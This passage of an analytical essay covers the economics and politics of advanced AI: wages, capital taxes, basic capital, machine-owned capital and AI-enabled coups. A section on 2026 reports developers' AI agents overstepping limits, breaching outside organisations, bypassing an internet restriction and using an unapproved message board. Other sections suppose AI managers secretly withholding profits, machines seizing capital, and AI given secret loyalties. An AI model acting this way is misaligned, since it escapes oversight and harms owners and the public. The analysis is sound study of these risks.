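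The example is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so for work that people specifically want a person to do. Football fans want to watch people play, and better robots would not be a substitute. If people always spent a tenth of their income on things they wanted only from other people, labour's share of income could never fall below about a tenth, and wages would grow with the economy. Restrepo's result excludes this possibility because he assumes that enough compute can reproduce any kind of work. Nobody knows what share of a much larger income people would spend on such things. The workers would also depend on the tastes of whoever owned the machines, since the owners would have most of the money to spend.

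The remaining argument that people could still earn wages is comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The better country has limited time and resources, so it gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. Likewise, firms could still hire people as bookkeepers even if machines were better at the job. If the compute needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work could earn £30 designing medicines, a firm would gain by using it for medicines and paying the bookkeeper anything less than £30 for that hour.

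Restrepo agrees that wages would stay above zero for this reason. But as compute became plentiful, bookkeeping done by a fixed number of people would fall further and further behind the rest of the economy, and the machines would have to do it as well. Wages would then settle at the value of the compute that each worker saved, while output went on growing. Labour's share of income could be no larger than

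human compute / (human compute + machine compute)

where human compute is the computing power it would take to reproduce everybody's work.

Compute might stay scarce for years after machines can do everything, and comparative advantage might protect many wages during that time. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and, using a 2023 estimate, all the world's computers at 10^21, which is equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much compute, or about 16 to 23 doublings. But the calculation assumes that a machine needs as much compute as a brain to do the same job. It may need far less, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

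Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. They could in principle set up a zone without AI, produce the old way and earn their old wages, so in a competitive market nobody could hire all of them for less. Individual workers could still lose heavily. If AI suddenly mastered the last task in a profession that machines could not do, wages in that profession would drop at once.

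The argument also fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help expand the energy supply, and even if it did not, workers' losses would go to the owners of land and other scarce resources. But a worker who rents her home and owns none of these resources could still be poorer than before.

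### What has happened to the labour share so far?

The labour share in the United States has fallen to its lowest level since records began in 1947. It was 52.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 53.7 per cent in the first, according to official figures reported in Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) puts the average for the decade so far at about 55.6 per cent. In the third quarter the share was 1.6 per cent, or nearly one percentage point, lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) data series. Hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation over the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

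Small movements in these figures mean little, because the bureau often revises them. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* explains that the bureau later raised that figure, which is why the 54.1 per cent it announced in May was also a record low. By the summer the bureau had cut the 54.1 per cent to 53.7.

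The longer decline in the labour share is real, but it started decades before modern AI, as unions weakened and companies moved well-paid factory jobs abroad. Automation probably contributed as well, and AI may have added to it recently, but economists cannot separate these causes, or tell where the economy is heading, from the labour share alone. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the share of income going to AI rises at first even if people remain essential and later regain what they lost. Economists would therefore expect the labour share to fall early on whether or not machines eventually do everything.

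### Cash payments and shares in capital

If wages shrank to a small part of income, most people would need money from somewhere else. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating them would make up for missing insurance rather than interfere with an efficient market. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, they would have insured themselves against a technology that made their skills worthless, and the winners would now be paying the losers. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology before anyone has thought of it, so those payments have to come through taxes and transfers.

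Universal basic income is the simplest transfer. Trials have generally found that it improves well-being and does little to reduce how much people work, but no country has adopted it permanently. Growiec and colleagues point out that the payment does not by itself close the gap between rich and poor. If one person earns £20,000 and another £200,000, an extra £10,000 each leaves them £180,000 apart, though the richer person now has seven times as much instead of ten. The effect on inequality depends mostly on who pays for the payments.

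The payment also has to grow with the economy. If average income is £40,000 and rises by 10 per cent a year, a basic income fixed at £10,000 starts at a quarter of the average and falls below 4 per cent within twenty years. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour tying the payment to income from capital, which grows fastest in their model.

Universal basic capital grows automatically with the assets that produce the income. In a version Garman proposed in 2025, large companies would have to transfer some of their shares to a public fund, and every citizen would have an equal claim on it. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad.

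People must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. In the early 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold them cheaply because they needed cash immediately. But a stake that nobody can sell is more like a right to a payment than ordinary property.

### What a government could tax

The table gives Growiec and colleagues' long-run results for an economy run by transformative AI. Every policy except universal basic capital uses the revenue to pay everyone a basic income.

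| Policy | Ownership of capital | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including robots and computing hardware | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build robots and computing hardware | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Probably lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Probably lower |
| Tax on AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged |

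A tax on AI software is often called a token tax, after the small units of text that language models process. It might work well at first, because even fewer people own leading AI systems than own other capital. But if software became so cheap and plentiful that its share of income fell towards zero, the tax would raise almost nothing. It would go on raising money if a few companies kept the price of software high.

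A tax on capital would fall on the income that the hardware earns. If the rate were 100 per cent and the government shared out the revenue equally, everyone would have the same income as under equal ownership. But the owners would have strong reasons to hide their assets or move them abroad. Permits might be harder to evade, because a company would have to buy them before it built anything.

Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality, and that it would have to be global. Factories now tend to stay near skilled workers, but robot factories could go almost anywhere, so investors could more easily avoid one country's tax. Faster growth would also let capital shift between countries sooner. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and one raises its tax on capital, so investors put all their new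 money in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but within a year if it earns 100 per cent.

Albrecht objects that even a global tax might hurt the people it was meant to help. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax on capital income means capital must earn 8 per cent before tax. People save less, and firms buy less equipment until the remaining equipment earns that much. Workers then have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall. He adds that the features that would let capital grow explosively, such as factories that can build copies of themselves anywhere, would also make the tax easy to avoid.

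His objection is strongest during the transition, when most people still live on wages. Once wages are a tiny part of income, a capital tax cannot reduce them by much, and its main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

Taxing land does not reduce its supply. Korinek and Stiglitz reason that once machines can replace workers and companies can build more machines as needed, growth will eventually be limited by something nobody can produce more of, such as land. The gains will then go to its owners, whom a government can tax without discouraging production. A landlord who pays 80 per cent of his rental income in tax still earns more by letting a field than by leaving it empty.

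But land and other natural resources now earn no more than about 5 per cent of income, according to Trammell and Patel. Even if governments took all of it and shared it equally, each person would receive only a twentieth of the average income. Trammell and Patel expect this share to rise eventually, as solar panels and robot factories fill the available space, but perhaps not for a long time. The value of a field is also hard to separate from the value of its irrigation system, and taxing irrigation discourages people from building it. A land tax therefore suits an economy that has run short of land, but in the model of Growiec and colleagues the scarce input is hardware.

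A consumption tax would not discourage saving if its rate never changed, and it could raise a lot of money during the transition. It would fail if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more machines. Trammell and Patel add that a flat consumption tax would not stop ownership from becoming ever more concentrated. They would rather redistribute capital itself, for example by taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones.

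### What redistribution takes for granted

All these policies need somebody to value the assets, pay out the money and force unwilling owners to comply. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. That leaves open why a government would keep paying people whose work it did not need.

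Even a generous payment would give people no say over what the machines did. If machines set the payment and later cut it, a family living on it would need some way to reverse the cut, which the payment itself does not provide.

Growiec and colleagues consider one economy in which AI systems accumulate their own capital and another in which they seize all capital. The researchers' policy analysis assumes that no such seizure happens. If it did, they write, the machines could set people's incomes at any level, including zero.

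## Would people who own the machines still control them?

Besides earning income from her property, an owner can normally stop others from using it, sell it, replace whoever manages it, and go to court if somebody takes it. If people kept these powers over robots and data centres, they could keep directing the economy even if they did none of the work. But they might sell their assets to machines, let machines manage them without being able to judge the machines' work, or find that nobody would enforce their property rights.

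### Selling to the machines

Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if AI systems could act as economic agents, buying and using resources for their own ends. They draw on Korinek's 2017 model, which adapts Thomas Malthus's argument that a population grows until it runs short of resources. In the model, people and AI agents compete for the same limited resources, which both need to survive and multiply.

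The outcome of this Malthusian race depends on how well each side turns work into goods, and how cheaply it turns goods into more workers. AI agents become more productive than people and cheaper to make. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years. At that rate, a fixed sum buys about a thousand times as much computing power after twenty years, while the food and housing needed to raise a child change very little. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that people lose the race in the long run unless they act to prevent it.

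People might welcome the early stages, when AI agents mostly buy things that people have little direct use for, such as silicon, and both sides gain from trade. Later, there are enough agents to push up the prices of land and energy.

Higher land prices do not hurt a family that already owns its home and a field, as long as it keeps them. But Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted to sell, because machines may be more patient than people and may also earn more from the same asset. If an asset earns a steady income, a buyer who discounts future income at a rate *r* will pay up to

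income / *r*

Suppose a field earns £1,000 a year. An owner who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values it at £20,000, while a machine that discounts at 2 per cent values it at £50,000. If the machine could also make the field earn £3,000 a year, it would pay up to £150,000. The owner might happily accept £100,000 without being cheated, since that is five times what the field is worth to her.

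The sale need not make her family poorer. If she invested the money in something that rose in value as fast as land, her grandchildren could buy a field. But people who sell because they are impatient will probably spend some of the money, and their grandchildren may then be unable to afford any land.

Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that it may be necessary to limit people's ability to sell such resources to AI agents. People could then keep using their land however expensive it became, which they call a type of human "reservation". Energy, unlike land, is used up, so people would need permanent rights to a regular supply. Alternatively, people could receive an income that rose with the prices of land and energy.

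One objection is that these resources might never become scarce enough to matter. People use only a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might overcome one shortage after another. Overcoming these shortages would weaken the case for a reservation, but it would not create more land where people already want to live.

A reservation would also protect people's living standards better than their control. They could decide what to do with their own land, but would have no say over the economy outside it. They would need somebody to defend the boundary. In 1887 the United States Congress began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots, and the government opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Congress at first barred most plot owners from selling for 25 years, but loosened the rule in 1906. By 1934 Native American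 landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. The restriction on selling gave little protection because a more powerful society could change it.

### Growing richer while owning a smaller share

People could also lose most of the economy without selling anything. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual human–TAI economy", in which transformative AI (TAI) systems respect human property but control the income from their own work and use it to build up capital. Human managers might give the systems this control to gain market share, or the systems might take it by force. The systems might become legal persons, make agreements on behalf of the companies that own them, act through human "puppets", or break the law.

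Suppose people start with 90 per cent of all capital, and their capital grows by 2 per cent a year. Machines hold the other 10 per cent, and theirs grows by 10 per cent a year.

| Years from the start | People's capital | Machines' capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 134 | 67 | 67% |
| 40 | 199 | 453 | 31% |
| 60 | 295 | 3,045 | 9% |

People lose their majority share after about 29 years, although nobody has taken anything from them. After 60 years, they own over three times as much as they did at the start, but only about 9 per cent of the total.

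Whether people feel richer depends on what they want to buy. Manufactured goods would probably be very cheap. But total capital has grown about 33-fold, and if land prices have kept pace, people's capital will buy only about a tenth as much land as before. Homeowners will be safe, but renters may struggle to afford housing. A relative loss of power can therefore become an absolute one for some people, even if the machines respect all property rights.

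The result depends on how much faster the machines' wealth grows than people's. If people could invest in the same businesses as the machines, both would earn the same return, and the gap in growth would depend only on how much each saved. With a return of 10 per cent, the wealth of machines that reinvested everything would grow by 10 per cent a year, while the wealth of people who spent four-fifths of their return would grow by 2 per cent. People could keep their share by also reinvesting all their investment income, but few families would do that for 60 years.

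Growiec and colleagues expect the gap for another reason. In their account, the human economy still depends partly on human work and stays relatively stagnant, while the AI economy booms and needs human work less and less. They add that inequality among people might eventually fall, because the machines would receive the gains from faster growth. They also warn that the two economies, sharing one planet, might clash over energy, land and minerals, and that the machines might then stop respecting human property.

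### Managers that owners cannot judge

Legal scholars have already designed a type of company that people would own and AI systems would run. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Its purpose is to make AI agents accountable. Agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear, so it may be impossible to tell which one caused an accident. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate that investigators could trace to a named human owner.

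The owner would start by giving an AI manager a secret digital key that let it spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager could also issue limited permissions to other AI agents. It might let one agent spend up to $100 and another read documents but buy nothing. Banks and suppliers would check an agent's permission before dealing with it.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to encourage good behaviour even in managers that do not care about the law. A manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and a company that harms people may lose both in court. A manager also has reason to check its subordinates carefully, since a subordinate with different goals might waste the company's resources. Companies that did this badly would tend to go bankrupt.

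The arrangement makes it easier to find the owner, but it gives day-to-day control to whichever system holds the key. The owner can still take profits out of the company or close it. Arbel and colleagues recognise that the manager's goals might differ from the owner's. They say the owner could withdraw all the assets, but might make more money by letting a successful manager use some of them for its own goals, as a kind of salary.

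Being able to withdraw profits helps an owner control an AI manager only if she knows how large the profits could have been. Suppose a company earns 12 per cent a year on its capital, and the manager pays the owner 8 per cent and secretly spends the rest on its own projects. If similar companies pay 7 per cent, she will think her manager is excellent. Competition might solve the problem if another manager offered her 9 per cent, but not if all the managers were copies of one system and kept back similar amounts. Human managers can also deceive shareholders, but shareholders can hire human auditors who are about as capable as the managers.

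Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, under which an owner can usually lose no more than her stake. This would encourage people to use A-corps but give owners less reason to watch what their companies do. Arbel and colleagues are open to making owners liable for more if experience shows the need.

Critics might say that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by helping machines gather resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, much of the income from automation may go to a few AI companies. They say governments could tax A-corps, ban AI from critical industries, or let companies grow only after they had proved trustworthy. If a manager behaved well until it was strong enough to turn against people, courts could seize its assets, and other A-corps that profited from a peaceful economy might help stop it. These are serious replies, but they depend on voters,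 courts and other machines, so they do little to show that the owners themselves would be in control.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

If any owners can control their machines, AI developers should be able to, because they build the systems, run them on computers they own or rent, and employ many of the people who understand them best. But in 2026, developers' own AI agents repeatedly did things they weren't authorized to do.

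In July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded about a week after the attack ended that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part and used an unapproved message board. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had bypassed a restriction on its internet access.

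These incidents show that an owner can have legal title, technical expertise and a working off-switch, and still learn too late what its machines are doing. Agents can cause such incidents without seeking power. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

But the developers did not permanently lose control. OpenAI contained the agents in July, stopped the affected training run in September and paused much of its other work with its most capable models. Some of the agents were in tests that asked them to hack and had faulty barriers, so their behaviour may not show how agents act in an ordinary office. The incidents also do not show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many breaches went unnoticed.

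They are also only indirect evidence about machines that make better decisions than people. Experts could tell that what the agents had done was wrong once they saw it, but the owner of a superior machine often could not judge its actions this way.

### Who would enforce the title?

Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the people who hold and enforce property rights have not always been the most intelligent. If machines were only somewhat more intelligent than people, people might still assert their ownership, for example by threatening to switch off the computers the machines ran on. If the gap became too large, people might be no more able to enforce their property rights than a two-year-old would be against adults.

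People who couldn't protect their property themselves might still keep it if enough machines protected it from other machines. A two-year-old, for example, can inherit a house through a trust. She can't enforce her rights, so adults do it for her. If the trustee sells the house and spends the money, a court can order him to repay her.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live comfortably among vastly more capable robots if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares these people, living on their "retirement income", to someone who retires abroad. The retiree has few skills to sell. She needs affordable goods and neighbours who respect her property, but they don't need to share her values. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, lists the post among Hanson's contributions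 to a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to wipe out humanity.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that others who become much richer might outbid people's descendants for scarce things such as homes with sea views. He says this would matter less if the others preferred mountains, so people might benefit from neighbours with different values. He thinks modest savings and secure property rights could still support many descendants. *Chalmers Reply #2* argues that older generations could pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties, and that enforcing such contracts would be easier than proving that every future AI will have good values.

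Hanson's argument requires powerful machines to keep obeying the law when they could gain by robbing people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay responding to him, gives selfish reasons why they might, even if they had no compassion. Law protects the weak when those who hold most of the power in a society will side with the victim of a theft. Machines that wanted to rob people would have to assemble a coalition that held most of the power, and any machine they approached might report them. The robbery would also set a precedent, so each machine that took part would have more reason to fear that a new majority would later rob it.

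This protection would fail if one machine became more powerful than everyone else combined. The same essay identifies a clear line between people and machines as another danger, because each machine might then expect the others to side with it against people. The machines would also worry less about setting a precedent, because robbing people would look like a special case. The essay therefore recommends having many kinds of machines, including mixtures of people and machines, and warns against giving people and machines separate laws.

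One argument against reserving land for people is that a ban on selling it to machines might make the land easier for machines to take. The law would have to define who counted as a person and which land was theirs, and the essay warns against drawing that kind of line. Paying people an income linked to prices might draw a less obvious line, though somebody would still have to decide who was entitled to the income.

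Readers of Hanson's blog raised other objections. One replied to *Chalmers Reply #2* that property is only a social and political convention. Another, responding to *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that elites have cheated in markets for most of history, so the law would also have to prevent anyone from centralising power. A third asked why people who could build robots to value the law would not give them other good values. Hanson's proposal has an advantage over building good values into machines only if the machines would obey the law out of self-interest. That depends on many machines holding similar amounts of power, which nobody can guarantee.

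### Giving machines a reason to trade

Trade could give machines a more direct reason to leave people alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes violent conflict more likely by treating AI systems purely as property. If a system's goals differ from its owner's, the owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system will have reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

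Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They argue that a right not to be switched off would be less effective, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. Such a right would also help one side only by making the other worse off, whereas both sides gain from a contract. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. If both sides expected to make many more deals like this, they would have a reason to keep the peace.

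Suppose trade with people is worth £5 billion a year to the machines, and they discount the future at 5 per cent. Trade that continues for ever is then worth £100 billion to them. If they could gain £60 billion by seizing everything people own, after paying the costs of the conflict, they would do better to trade. If trade were worth only £2 billion a year, its total value would be £40 billion, and they would do better to attack. In general, trade keeps the peace only when

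*g* / *r* > *S*

where *g* is the machines' yearly gain from trade, *r* is their discount rate and *S* is their gain from seizing people's property.

However, *g* might become very small once machines were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein expect people to go on having something worth trading much longer than many others expect, partly because of comparative advantage. But comparative advantage does not ensure that human work is worth more to the machines than the land people live on. If the work were worth less, peace would again depend on other machines punishing theft.

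Salib and Goldstein say these rights are "not a panacea" and see them as the foundation for imposing legal duties on AI. The rights might well make people safer, but they would not help people keep control of the economy. Machines that can own property and make contracts could buy people's land, build up their own capital and come to own most of the economy.

### Is the real conflict between people?

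The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks that debates about people and machines distract from a conflict between groups of people. In his account, an AI system maximises a measurable objective, and people disagree about what that objective should be. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) gives the example of a social network that uses algorithms to maximise clicks on advertisements. If this damages teenagers' mental health, the company may still have plenty of control, because the algorithm is doing exactly what the company wants.

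Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, argues that objectives are set by whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy. He calls these the "means of prediction". A formula from Google DeepMind researchers helps explain why a few companies control so much of them:

*L* = *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28 + *L*₀

Here *L* is a language model's average prediction error, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the amount of training data. *A* and *B* are constants, and *L*₀ is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Halving the first term takes nearly 8 times as many adjustable values, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much data. A company can therefore keep improving its models by making them larger, but the cost rises rapidly and few organisations can afford it.

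Kasy argues that giving everyone ownership of their own data would not solve the problem. Suppose a health insurer pays 10,000 volunteers for their medical records and keeps their identities secret. The insurer learns from the records which publicly known traits predict a disease. It can then refuse to insure anyone with those traits, including people who never sold their records. No single volunteer could have prevented this by refusing, because the insurer needed only the general pattern. Small individual stakes in AI companies would have a similar weakness unless the shareholders voted together.

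Kasy therefore wants the people affected by AI systems to choose the systems' objectives collectively. One option is a panel of randomly selected citizens, like a jury, who would meet regularly, study the issues and decide. Another is to let each person either vote on an issue or pass their vote to someone they trust.

Kasy's argument is strongest for AI that still does what its owners want. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI reaches human-level intelligence and then rapidly improves itself. He also explains that choosing the objective may not be enough, because an algorithm does not account for consequences that nobody measures. This omission does more damage as the algorithm gets better at maximising its objective. A panel of citizens might therefore choose a sensible objective and still get a result that none of them wanted.

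The incidents of 2026 were not simply conflicts between groups of people, because the developers had not asked their agents to attack outside organisations. But people at those companies had decided to build the agents and run the tests, and the public had little say. At least until machines can act without human permission, the people who control the computing power will largely decide how much authority machines get.

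## Would governments still answer to their citizens?

Taxes on capital, public funds and property rights protect people only while a government enforces them. Citizens can vote governments out, and they also have influence because governments need their work, taxes and cooperation. If machines did all the work, including that of soldiers and officials, a government could manage without its citizens, and they might then be unable to make it keep its promises.

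### Why states have needed their citizens

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced much of the growth of European states to war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that rulers who wanted armies had to get money and men from reluctant subjects. Taking both by force was expensive, so rulers often bargained instead, and over the centuries they conceded legal rights, representative assemblies and public services.

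Modern states still depend on people in similar ways. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens, since skilled workers earn more. Tax collection and public order also rely mostly on voluntary compliance, because no government can coerce everyone all the time. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd.

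In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson used a related idea to explain why elites shared power in countries such as Britain, where Parliament gave the vote to many more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884. They argue that the elite feared revolution. The elite could have offered poorer people money instead, but could then have stopped paying once the unrest died down. The vote was a more believable promise because it gave poorer people a lasting say over taxes.

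In a simplified version of this argument, an elite does better to grant the vote when

*T* < *p* × *L*

Here *T* is what democracy would cost the elite in higher taxes, *p* is the chance of a revolution if the elite refuses democracy, and *L* is what the elite would lose in a revolution. Suppose democracy would cost the elite £20 billion and a revolution would cost it £100 billion. If the chance of revolution is 30 per cent, refusing costs £30 billion on average, so the elite accepts democracy. If automated police cut that chance to 5 per cent, refusing costs only £5 billion on average, so the elite keeps power to itself.

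Fear of revolution does not explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, though nobody expected them to overthrow the government. Legislators can also act on principle or in the hope of winning new supporters.

### An income that does not depend on people

Oil-rich countries partly show what happens when a government needs its people less. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government is funded largely by a resource such as oil, which brings in a lot of money but employs few people. Many such countries grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

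Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people's work brings in money and because voting or rebellion can threaten their hold on power. Full automation would remove the financial reason. Schools, for example, would no longer pay for themselves by producing better-paid taxpayers.

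Citizens' ability to threaten a ruler seems to explain some of the differences between oil states. *The Intelligence Curse* reports a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when they fear for their own survival. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a rebellion.

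A dictator who has something to fear can therefore spend oil money on good public services. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would protect people in an AI-rich state, because surveillance could reveal a revolt before it started and armed drones could defeat it. A ruler who had bought off a rebellion could also cut the payments once the danger passed, as Acemoglu and Robinson's argument would predict.

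Governments would probably collect much of their AI income by taxing companies. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that a rise in the corporate tax share towards levels like these would signal that the curse was taking hold. But a government that relied on a few AI companies for most of its revenue would still have to please those companies, for the same reason that it now has to listen to working taxpayers.

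### Does oil make countries less democratic?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by national output. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's democracy score five years earlier.

For each extra percentage point of oil reliance, a country's democracy score was about 0.035 points lower five years later. In the most reliant countries, such as Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, oil reliance was around 45 per cent, so oil alone accounted for a loss of about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a slightly larger effect, but exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and sends less money straight to the government.

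Ross considers several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people may demand less say over how it spends them. It can also buy support, pay for more police, or grow richer without the social changes that tend to produce democracy. But the link between taxes and democracy is disputed. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but little pressure for democracy.

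Oil countries may also differ from others in ways that statistical adjustments miss. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo relied mainly on that kind of comparison in a 2011 article, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that resources might have harmed democracy in only eight.

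Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had averaged across two different periods. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over the companies' local assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and began to collect the profits themselves.

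Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below the $100 threshold became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries below it did so at more than twice the rate of those above it, and with a threshold of $500 the ratio was five to one. Andersen and Ross still found a strong effect after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time. They also criticised the study of 53 countries for having no comparison group. Most of those countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

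Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia, also a large producer, ended a long dictatorship in the late 1990s. Smith and Waldner think the small Gulf monarchies also distort the statistics through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a curse and think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Ross's earlier study partly supports them, since the effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent when he made a separate allowance for the Arabian Peninsula.

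Oil income has therefore probably helped some autocrats stay in power since their governments began collecting it, but researchers disagree about how widely this holds. There is much less evidence on whether such income can destroy an established democracy. Andersen and Ross, for example, define the resource curse as a lower chance that a dictatorship will become democratic. If AI income works like oil income, their finding applies more directly to China than to the United States.

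Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its national output. By Ross's average figure, this should have lowered its score on his scale by almost half a point, before allowing for its higher income, but he saw no such effect there. The government saves its oil revenue in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

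Other countries may find this hard to copy. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry. He notes that Norway already had honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press when it discovered oil. Norwegians also continued to work and pay taxes. Their experience shows that a democracy can manage a large income from a source that employs few people, but no democracy has yet tried to live entirely on such an income.

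### What oil states still need from people

Every oil state has needed people to pump the oil and guard the ruler. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income. In February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government the Shah had left behind fell the same day. If machines had run the wells and carried the weapons, workers and soldiers could not have brought down the government by refusing to cooperate.

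Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government cannot badly mistreat the groups from which it recruits, and individual soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. Drago and Laine add that oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and their workers. AI would not run out and would probably keep improving. For both reasons, the danger may be greater with AI than it has been in oil states.

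The comparison with oil states could also overstate the danger, because income from AI might not go to governments. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a serious obstacle to democracy only when governments began taking profits that had gone to private companies. A government might be much weaker than the ruler of an oil state if AI profits went to many competing companies with millions of shareholders.

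A public fund that collected AI profits and paid everyone an income would reduce inequality, but it would also make the government more like that of an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would lose economic influence over the state while the state gained economic influence over them. Somebody who lived on a monthly government payment would risk more by joining a protest than somebody with a private employer.

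### Rule by a few people

Drago and Laine assume that people will command the machines, at least for a while. If so, a few people might be able to rule everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let leaders seize power with far fewer accomplices. A coup has always needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others, but AI could replace them. Davidson and colleagues also worry that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, or that a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

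Human reluctance to follow orders can matter a great deal, as it did in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it noted that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. If they had been machines that obeyed the president, they would not have held back, though machines that obeyed the law might have refused to go.

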